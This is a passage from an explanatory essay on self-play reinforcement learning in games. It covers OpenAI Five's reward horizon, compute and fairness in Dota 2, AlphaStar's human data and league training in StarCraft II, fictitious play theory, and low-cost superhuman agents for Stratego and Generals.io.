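How much weight the agent gives to rewards many minutes away depends on γ, the discount factor, because each time step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in game time:

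H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds. The base setting of γ = 0.9993 gives a horizon of about 180 seconds. A reward at that horizon, three minutes away, still counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away counts about 4%. With a 12-minute horizon, the reward ten minutes away would count 43%.

To test whether longer horizons help, the researchers continued training a skilled agent, which had been trained with a 3-minute horizon, using several different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons beat the starting version more often, up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. OpenAI Five's own horizon grew from 1 to 14 minutes over the project.

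The training data arrived in pieces of only 34 seconds, so rewards after the end of a piece could affect the update only through the value function's estimate of the situation at that point. The value function had been trained on pieces from later in the game, as in TD-Gammon. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long games to need a new kind of algorithm, such as one that plans on several time scales. The horizon experiment is good evidence that PPO could use rewards several minutes away, but not that the agent planned that far ahead, since the researchers measured only how often it won.

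### What the training cost

By the match against the world champions, training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computation over ten months. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second for a day, so the total is about 7 × 10^22 operations. This total covers only the computation for updating the network, which Berner and colleagues put at roughly 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on running the network during games, 30% on running the games themselves, and the rest on overheads. At their peaks, these three jobs used 1,536 GPUs, 1,440 GPUs and 172,800 CPUs, respectively.

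OpenAI (2019) reports that the agent accumulated about 45,000 years of Dota 2 experience. In August 2018, it lost to two professional teams at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI attributes its improvement since then mainly to eight times more training compute. That probably explains much of the improvement, but OpenAI also doubled the size of the LSTM three days after the second loss, which more than tripled the number of weights in the network.

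Each update used a batch of 1 to 3 million time steps. In smaller runs that tested the effect of batch size, an agent trained with batches of 983,000 steps instead of 123,000 needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a TrueSkill of 175. Each update used eight times as much data, so training with the larger batches took roughly three times as much data in total. The larger batches saved time but required more computation, although the time saved seemed to grow as the agent improved.

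The age of the training data mattered more than the team expected. At first, the machines playing the games finished a whole game before sending it for training. By then the network might have gone through thousands of updates, and the old data was often useless or harmful. In a later test, using data about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. The final system sent new data about once a minute while games were still in progress.

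Reusing data also hurt training. Using each piece two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it about six times left one agent below a TrueSkill of 75, worse than the hand-written program. The researchers increased reuse by running fewer games, so a lack of variety may account for some of the damage. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained on positions from its last 500,000 games. One likely reason for the difference is that a search result remains useful after the network has changed, whereas an advantage measures how an action worked out for the particular policy that played it.

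### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, two games to none. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes. It was the first time an AI had beaten reigning esports world champions, as Landi reported in *AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time* (2019).

Before each game, the teams took turns picking heroes from a pool of 17, instead of the usual 117. OpenAI did use look-ahead for these picks. The network could estimate its chance of winning from the first moments of a game, so OpenAI calculated that chance for all 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups. A program then picked the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best estimated chance if the opponent replied with its strongest picks. In the first game, OG's opening pick raised OpenAI Five's estimated chance from 52.8% to 65.1%, and OG's next two picks raised it again. But these estimates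 came from games in which OpenAI Five played both sides, so they predict how a line-up would do against another copy of OpenAI Five, not against OG.

OpenAI Five's two wins over OG are weak evidence on their own, because a team equal to OG would win both games a quarter of the time. Its earlier wins make the case much stronger. In Berner and colleagues' list of major matches, the games against OG were the last of 12 straight wins over professional teams, starting in October 2018. A team equal to its opponents would win 12 in a row about once in 4,000 attempts, though some of those games had fixed line-ups or other special conditions.

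OG may also not have been the strongest team at the time. Irpan (2019) noted that a ranking based on tournament results placed it about 11th. He did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams and could probably have beaten the higher-ranked ones with more training. OpenAI Five later won 99.4% of its games against the public.

### Was it a fair contest?

Human Dota 2 players have to move their view to follow distant fights and click on a unit to check some of its details. OpenAI Five received all of this information at once, as numbers, at every time step. It could not see enemies hidden from its team, although press reports sometimes described it as seeing the whole map. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, as saying that it saw only what "a human is allowed to see".

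*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected objections to OpenAI Five's advantages over human players. An article in Motherboard called them "basically cheating" and compared the agent to a team with programmable mice and telepathy. The mice refer to the agent's ability to name a target directly, while a person has to move a cursor to it. The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments in its 2018 matches when it interrupted spells or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though its reaction time was supposed to be close to theirs.

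In June 2018, OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged 80 milliseconds, clearly faster than a person's. Later that summer OpenAI raised it to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in how the agent played, arguing that its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. Against OG the average was 217 milliseconds. The agent saw every fourth frame and its action took effect one observation later, so the delay ranged from 167 to 267 milliseconds. Irpan found the reactions in that match more believable.

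The average human reaction time is usually given as about 250 milliseconds, but this figure comes from simple laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react more slowly during a real game, when they also have to notice the event and decide what to do. The gap between OpenAI Five and human players was therefore probably larger than the difference between the two averages.

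OpenAI defended its use of game data instead of images by saying that the project was about strategy and planning, not vision. Producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed, and the researchers did not believe that the difference significantly biased the comparison with people. OpenAI had also called the contest "relatively equitable" because people had learned from and adapted to its earlier one-on-one agent.

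Cost is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't make the contest equal. Nor does people's ability to adapt, because players can learn to cope with an opponent who has an unfair advantage. A better test would have given the agent a limited view that it had to move around the map, and measured how much weaker it became. Berner and colleagues report no such test, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It was probably greatest in team fights, where a player has to follow ten heroes and their spells within a few seconds. It probably explains less of the agent's success in choosing when to fight and which buildings to attack.

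Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair, because they differ in experience, fatigue and general knowledge of the world. OpenAI Five had played for 45,000 years and could not get nervous, while OG's players could draw on a lifetime outside the game. But organisers can at least make the view and the controls more equal. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged T1, the world champions of the similar game League of Legends, to play his company's model Grok 5 in 2026. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, he proposed that the AI would watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person.

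## Why did StarCraft II need human games and a league of opponents?

Self-play from scratch would almost never have found a working StarCraft II strategy through random exploration, so DeepMind started AlphaStar's training with human games. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and lose old skills, so DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a growing league of opponents.

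### Going round in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper. Training against paper then produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, but three rounds of training lead back to the start. Game theorists call such strategies non-transitive because A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

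A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

A procedure called fictitious play finds this mixture by having each player respond to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. Suppose two players both open with rock and switch only when another move looks better. Both then play paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper 12 times and so on.

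After the first 10 rounds, each player has played rock once, paper three times and scissors six times. An opponent who always played rock against these frequencies would gain an average of 0.3 points per round, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is the strategy's exploitability, the most anyone could gain against it per round. After 976 rounds, the frequencies are 33% rock, 36% paper and 31% scissors, and exploitability has fallen to 0.027. About a hundred times as many rounds have cut it to roughly a tenth. The players keep cycling through the three moves, and only their average frequencies approach the equilibrium.

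### The guarantee and its conditions

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute solutions to games. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players in Brown's 1951 paper update their strategies in turn, whereas most later work has them update at the same time. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that both versions work in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

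The zero-sum condition matters because fictitious play can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium without it. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches one, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, adapted fictitious play to games with many steps and hidden information, such as poker. Their version replaces exact calculation with machine learning. Reinforcement learning approximates a best response to the opponents' average strategy, and a second learner tracks the player's own average strategy by imitating its past behaviour. The theory allows approximate best responses only if their errors shrink to zero over time, and it assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done.

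Even when the guarantee holds, it may take very long to become useful. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√t, but fictitious play is slower than this in some two-player zero-sum games, contrary to a 1959 conjecture by Samuel Karlin. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game for every whole number k from 2 upwards in which exploitability shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/k). For k = 4, the game has 20 moves per player, and cutting exploitability to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games were designed to be slow, so convergence in StarCraft need not be as slow, but no general theorem can guarantee that it is faster.

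One-on-one StarCraft is a two-player zero-sum game, so it meets the theorem's basic condition. But no one can compute an exact best response in a game this large, and the agents DeepMind later entered on the online ladder were the latest versions, not averages over their history. The theorem is still a good reason to train against old versions, but it doesn't guarantee that AlphaStar would end up close to an equilibrium.

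### A rating plus a cycle

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly without any such averaging. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that plain self-play works when beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. That condition holds if a single number describes each agent's strength and the stronger agent has the advantage in every pairing, as the Elo system assumes. They prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, which works like a rating, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out across the set of opponents.

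Suppose agent A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A and C are even. If each agent's rating is its average advantage over the group, measured from 50% and counting zero against itself, A is rated 10 percentage points, B zero and C −10. Based on the differences between these ratings, A should beat B 60% of the time, B should beat C 60% and A should beat C 70%. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 percentage points.

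Self-play can raise an agent's rating, but where strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it only moves the agent from one strategy in the cycle to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or lack information, as in poker and StarCraft. In Go both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would never need to randomise, although imperfect players can still beat one another in cycles.

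A game with a large cyclic part may have no best agent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore look for the Nash equilibrium of a population, which is the mixture of agents that no agent in the population can beat on average. They also warn against discarding agents too early. In a population of only rock and paper, for example, rock would seem useless because no agent yet plays scissors, which rock beats.

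StarCraft's designers balanced its units so that each has strengths and weaknesses against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the statement released with the final results, uses Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals to illustrate a rock-paper-scissors cycle. It also reports that even fictitious self-play had not produced strong agents.

### Why exploration was not enough

In the counters game, an agent with a bad habit needed only one random move to discover a better one, but a new StarCraft strategy may take thousands of coordinated actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft, and then control them well. An agent that completes only some of these steps wastes resources and is more likely to lose, so reinforcement learning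 makes further attempts less likely.

If a plan needed 20 particular decisions and an agent exploring at random had a 10% chance of making each one, it would make all 20 once in 10^20 attempts on average. DeepMind concluded that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies, even with a strong league.

OpenAI Five trained without human games, but OpenAI supplied human knowledge in other ways, such as scripting item purchases and rewarding the agent for gaining gold and destroying towers. AlphaStar's basic reward was only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of how long the game took, so it needed another source of knowledge about how to play.

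### 971,000 human games

The human data came from 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22% of the ladder. For each of StarCraft's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, a network learned to predict the human player's next action from what that player could see. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-against-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in computer opponents, from 87% to 96%. The imitating agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

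This stage was meant mainly to teach the policy many different strategies, rather than to make it as strong as possible. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this variety because reinforcement learning tends to abandon any strategy that needs practice before it works. They used the human games in two further ways to prevent this.

AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the policy it had learned by imitating human players. It could still change its play if the change won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty. If people sometimes built aircraft in a certain situation, the penalty discouraged the agent from dropping that option completely.

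The main agents, which DeepMind intended to enter on the ladder, also received rewards for following the plan of a randomly chosen human game. The plan consisted of the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. To score the build order, the program counted how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn the agent's order into the human's. Each of these rewards was active only 25% of the time. In some training games, and on the ladder, the agent had no plan to follow and could choose its own strategy.

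To see how much each use of human data contributed, DeepMind trained smaller versions of AlphaStar on one map, with Protoss against Protoss:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and build-order rewards | 1,540 |

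On this scale, a player that does nothing has a rating of 0, the built-in Very Easy opponent has 418 and the built-in Elite opponent has 603. Without human data, the agent was weaker than Very Easy, a program designed for beginners. Starting from human games made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent near human play, and more with it.

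These tests are strong evidence that AlphaStar needed human games at this scale of training. They don't rule out that an agent could learn StarCraft by self-play from scratch with longer training, because each run lasted only 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full run. The test opponents had also started from human games, which may have favoured agents familiar with human strategies.

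### Choosing the right opponents

A good starting point does not stop an agent from forgetting. Uniform fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays all past versions equally often, would preserve old skills, but it spends many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. DeepMind's alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses past opponent B for agent A with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), summed over all candidates C

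where P[A beats B] is A's estimated win rate against B, and f turns win rates into weights. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on harder opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent has three possible opponents:

| Agent's win rate | Weight, (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

Uniform selection would give each opponent a third of the games. The difference is greater in a large league. Suppose an agent faces 900 past players and beats 899 of them in 95% of games each, but always loses to the last. Uniform selection would pick that last player once in 900 games on average, so the agent could ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. Squared weights would give that player 31% of the games.

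The drawback is that an agent learns little from an opponent that beats it every time. For struggling agents, DeepMind instead used x(1 − x), the same weight as in the card-game agent Alpha-Kitten. The agent would then play 18%, 50% and 32% of its games against the three opponents in the table.

DeepMind compared four ways of choosing opponents, again in the smaller setting. Besides the rating, it measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

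| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent rated almost as high as the best method's. But the agent could no longer reliably beat some of its old versions, and it lost more often than it won against the hardest of them. Training only against past versions preserved those skills but slowed learning, because the agent played fewer games against its strongest current opponent. Combining the two methods preserved the old skills while keeping learning fast.

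### Main agents and exploiters

Past versions of an agent can only expose weaknesses they have learned to exploit. If none of them learned to use aircraft well, the agent may beat them all without having any defence against aircraft. League training therefore adds agents trained to find such weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws, without trying to become the best player.

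| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions if it wins under 20% | After winning over 70% against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
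| League exploiter | All past players | After winning over 70% against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter needs to beat only the current main agents, so it can specialise in a trick that any other player would stop easily. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents train against it, and the matchmaking keeps selecting it for as long as they keep losing to it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Resetting an exploiter restores the full range of strategies it learned from human games, so it can find a different one to exploit next time.

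Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues by pitting each league's least exploitable mixture of players against the other's. On this measure, the same additions raised the score from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The ratings probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the test opponents included early league exploiters, a type of opponent that only the full league had trained against.

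The full league had 12 agents learning at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the league, which explains part of this difference but not nearly all of it. StarCraft evidently has many cycles, but the main agents mostly avoided going round them, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

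### Grandmaster, but not proven superhuman

DeepMind tested the three main agents on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, using anonymous accounts. After 44 days of league training, the Protoss agent had a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. All three were in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The corresponding agents trained only by imitation had ratings of 3,607, 3,947 and 3,544.

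About 90,000 players had a rank on that server, so up to 180 of them may have been better. One professional, Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO and worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,335. Under the rating formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. Each agent's final rating came from only 30 games, so its standard error was roughly 130 points even if every opponent was equally strong. The Protoss agent might therefore have been slightly better than TLO or clearly worse.

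The ladder test showed that AlphaStar could beat most very good players who did not know they were playing it. To prove it was superhuman, AlphaStar would have to beat the best professionals, and the test did not include a series of games against them. The test also used only four maps and did not measure what opponents could learn by playing the same agent repeatedly.

### How fast is too fast?

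An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 in December 2018, first TLO and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. The games were all Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind used a different agent from the league's Nash mixture in each game, so neither professional could study one agent over several games.

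The fairness of these wins depends largely on speed, because a player who can give separate orders to many units during a battle can win even with a worse plan. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because of rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command many times, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. These bursts seriously weaken the original argument, because an agent that makes 1,000 actions per minute during a ten-second battle and 132 per minute for the next 50 seconds also averages 277. An agent's actions can also be more precise than a person's. AlphaStar saw details of all visible units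 on the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind then spent seven days training a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game.

The version that reached Grandmaster had to use a camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. This short window restrained bursts that an average over a whole game would have allowed. But each action could include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game could count it as up to three. The limit therefore allowed bursts of up to 792 counted actions per minute. In Zerg games, which had the highest rates, AlphaStar averaged 259 and peaked at 1,192, compared with 317 and 4,199 for human players. Human peaks may include many repeated keystrokes that achieve nothing, so they are a generous standard for judging AlphaStar's speed.

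TLO, who helped to set the limits, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". In DeepMind's smaller experiments, removing the action limit lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392, and doubling the limit lowered it to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have refined small-scale fighting instead of learning varied strategies. These results are some evidence that the final agent did not depend on extreme speed, but they don't show how much speed helped against TLO and MaNa, because those games used different agents and looser limits.

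### Trying the league with less computing power

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found that copying AlphaStar's league was not enough to keep agents using a variety of units. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the league for Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map, using 288 graphics processors. They estimated that AlphaStar's league had processed training data about 50 times faster. Within five days, their agents were relying on the same five unit types and had almost stopped using the others.

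The exploiters were the main difficulty. Training each one for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With shorter attempts, exploiters that restarted from the imitated policy could not catch up with a main agent that never reset, so the main agent learned little from playing them.

Han and colleagues responded by adding more human knowledge and changing how exploiters started. They trained six imitators, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for some exploiters. Other exploiters continued training from earlier exploiters that had done well against the main agent. Hand-written rules also pushed the main agent towards certain decisions, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. The league's variety recovered, but so many things changed at once that it is hard to know which mattered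 most.

Lack of computing power may not explain the whole collapse. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four types of combat and support unit against other Zerg players in its ladder games. Variety may be less useful in this match-up, and training all three races together may have kept AlphaStar's league more diverse.

The improved agent, TStarBot-X, won all its games against a player from Diamond, a middle-to-high league, and nine of ten against two players from Master, the league just below Grandmaster. These results are well short of AlphaStar's, because both Master players specialised in other races but had to play Zerg, and the agent did not have to use a camera. The agent also learned, for a while, to build anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even before seeing any aircraft, because a strong exploiter then in the league used a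 wall to prepare an air attack.

Another Tencent team questioned how well AlphaStar's exploiters had worked even at full scale. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar in 2023 and found that its exploiters became less and less able to beat the main agent. This could mean that the main agent was becoming robust, which is how Vinyals and colleagues took the same trend in their own main exploiters, or that the exploiters were failing to find weaknesses that still existed. AlphaStar's ladder games support the second explanation. It rarely scouted effectively, and Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun turrets built beside the enemy base.

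In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues gave most exploiters a specific human build order to practise until their next reset. Some started from the latest main agent and refined build orders that already won often. Others started from the policy trained by imitation and practised build orders that the main agent carried out badly. The system also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and received a reward when scouting made its predictions more accurate.

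After ten days of training with equal computing power, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents of both systems against every player in the two leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent, a weakness the average alone would not reveal. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The test favoured ROA-Star somewhat, since it had trained against the more varied exploiters in its own league.

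ROA-Star needed less computing power than AlphaStar, though Huang and colleagues' own figures suggest a smaller reduction than the "orders of magnitude" they describe. Its main agent trained for 44 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for each of AlphaStar's main agents. Counting all the agents in each league, the difference is roughly a factor of 13, and much of that comes from training one race instead of three.

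Huang and colleagues also let professionals look for weaknesses. Three Protoss specialists, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world for that race, each played 20 games against ROA-Star on one map and could study replays during the breaks. ROA-Star's win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. Against herO, ranked second, it won three games out of five. Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, but its 32 wins in 60 games against the three specialists are about what one would expect from a player of equal strength.

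## How much computation does superhuman self-play need now?

Two recent agents trained on small budgets beat the best human players of games with hidden information. Ataraxos learned the board game Stratego for a few thousand dollars, and another agent learned the online strategy game Generals.io in a week on four GPUs. Neither needed records of human games or a league of training opponents like AlphaStar's.

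### Why ordinary tree search fails at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board.

AlphaGo Zero could copy the current position onto a simulated board and try out moves, but a Stratego player can't do this because the opponent's pieces are hidden. Guessing those pieces, searching as if both sides could see everything, and averaging the results over many guesses leads to bad moves. Suppose your General, the second-highest piece, can capture a Captain. The capture would show your opponent which piece is the General, and keeping that secret may be worth more than taking a Captain. The search misses this because it assumes the opponent already knows.

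The averaged search is also too optimistic. If the flag could be in either the left or the right corner, each guess places it in one of them, and the search counts the position as won because it can attack that corner. The real player has to pick a corner without knowing where the flag is.

Poker programs avoid these errors by tracking how likely each possible enemy hand is and working out a strategy for all of them together. That is feasible with 1,326 two-card hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give 10^66 for each player, but that is the number for both players combined.)

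### DeepNash: Stratego without search

DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced by Perolat and colleagues, used no search. Its network chose each move directly from the information visible to the player and a record of the last 40 moves. The aim was to approach a Nash equilibrium, and the main obstacle was that self-play tends to cycle through strategies instead of converging.

Their solution, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the reward. Each player has a reference policy and pays a penalty for choosing an action that has become more likely than it was under the reference:

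new reward = reward − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′))

Here π is the player's policy, a is the action taken, and primes mark the opponent's policy and action. Each player gains what the other loses, so the game stays zero-sum. With this change, learning settles at a single point instead of circling. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ, and at equilibrium both show heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and a reference policy of 99.9% heads for both players, learning converges to 90% heads for the matching player and 26% for the opponent. Using those policies as the new references gives 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%. AlphaStar's training similarly penalized moving away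 from human play, but its reference never changed.

The convergence proof covers an exact version of the method. Nobody can check how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because the check requires a best response to it, which is infeasible to compute in Stratego. The trained policy also gave every bad move a small probability, so an opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for a blunder. DeepMind reduced this problem with further training that removed moves with probabilities below about 3%.

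Training DeepNash took 7.21 million updates with 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. It was clearly an expert player, ranking third behind two people in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

### Ataraxos: adding a network that guesses the pieces

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues achieved more at far lower cost in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). The paper appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 as *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*.

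Ataraxos first learned a policy through self-play, by increasing the probability of moves that led to wins. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports a total of 163 million games. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), the changes to the policy after games were large early in training and smaller later, to prevent cycling.

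A second network learned to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces from how they had moved. During a match, the program uses this network to sample likely arrangements, then simulates what might follow from each candidate move before choosing one. It therefore never has to consider all 10^33 arrangements.

Ataraxos then played 20 online games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew four and lost one. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program's strategy stayed fixed throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses without the program adapting to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it at the 2025 world championship. This is much better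 evidence of superhuman play than DeepNash's ranking, because it includes a long series against arguably the best player ever.

### Generals.io: plain self-play on wins and losses

According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that in games with hidden information, algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which was used for OpenAI Five. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested how well PPO could play with as few additions as possible.

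In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, build up armies and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They see only their own squares and adjacent ones. Both move at the same time every half second. The agent received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and always trained against the current version of itself.

An earlier agent from the same project needed much more help. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the work, describes how the agent first learned to imitate 16,320 games involving strong players. It then trained against a pool of three past versions of itself, with extra rewards for land, armies and castles. Without the pool and the extra rewards, it settled into constant attacking, which good defenders could beat.

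The new agent still had some help. An untrained agent moving at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so training began with the generals two to six squares apart, and the gap widened in five stages. Straka and colleagues also specified by hand what the agent would remember, including where it had last seen enemy armies.

Two inexpensive additions made a measurable difference. The agent that played on the ladder used an average of the network's weights over training:

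average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

The average covers roughly the last thousand rounds of training. In three large runs, the averaged network was weaker than the unaveraged one for the first few thousand rounds, when it still contained a lot of the random starting weights. From round 4,000 onwards it was stronger at every test, by 65 Elo points on average, though the lead had shrunk to 32 by round 39,000. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves skills against opponents the agent no longer meets. If so, it partly serves the same purpose as AlphaStar's training against past versions, but the tests do not establish why the averaged network is stronger.

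The other addition was to train only on the quarter of decisions with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many decisions come from games that are already won or lost, where the advantage is close to zero and there is little to learn. Straka and colleagues compared four settings, with five 24-hour runs each:

| Share of decisions kept | Training rounds in 24 hours | Average Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
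| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 |

The settings were about equally strong after the same number of games, so the gain came from faster rounds. The tests support discarding some decisions, but not 25% in particular, because one of the five runs at 25% ended below every unfiltered run.

Extra rewards for armies and land would still have helped early in training. Agents trained with them led agents trained only on wins and losses by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48 hours. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training, and the final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns. But the agents with extra rewards still had a large lead in two of the four pairs of runs when the test ended.

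The final agent trained for seven days on four H200 GPUs. It topped all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial that ended in June 2026. Against the two highest-rated human players, it won 189–67 and 32–18, leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. No player could make more than one move per half second, but the agent needed only about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop. Part of its lead may come from reacting faster than a person, who has to see, decide and click. The game has only several thousand active players and no professional scene comparable to StarCraft's, so its best players are probably easier to surpass.

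The result shows that a league is unnecessary for reaching this level in Generals.io. It is weaker evidence about whether StarCraft II needs one, because Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison, and Generals.io has far fewer kinds of units and decisions.

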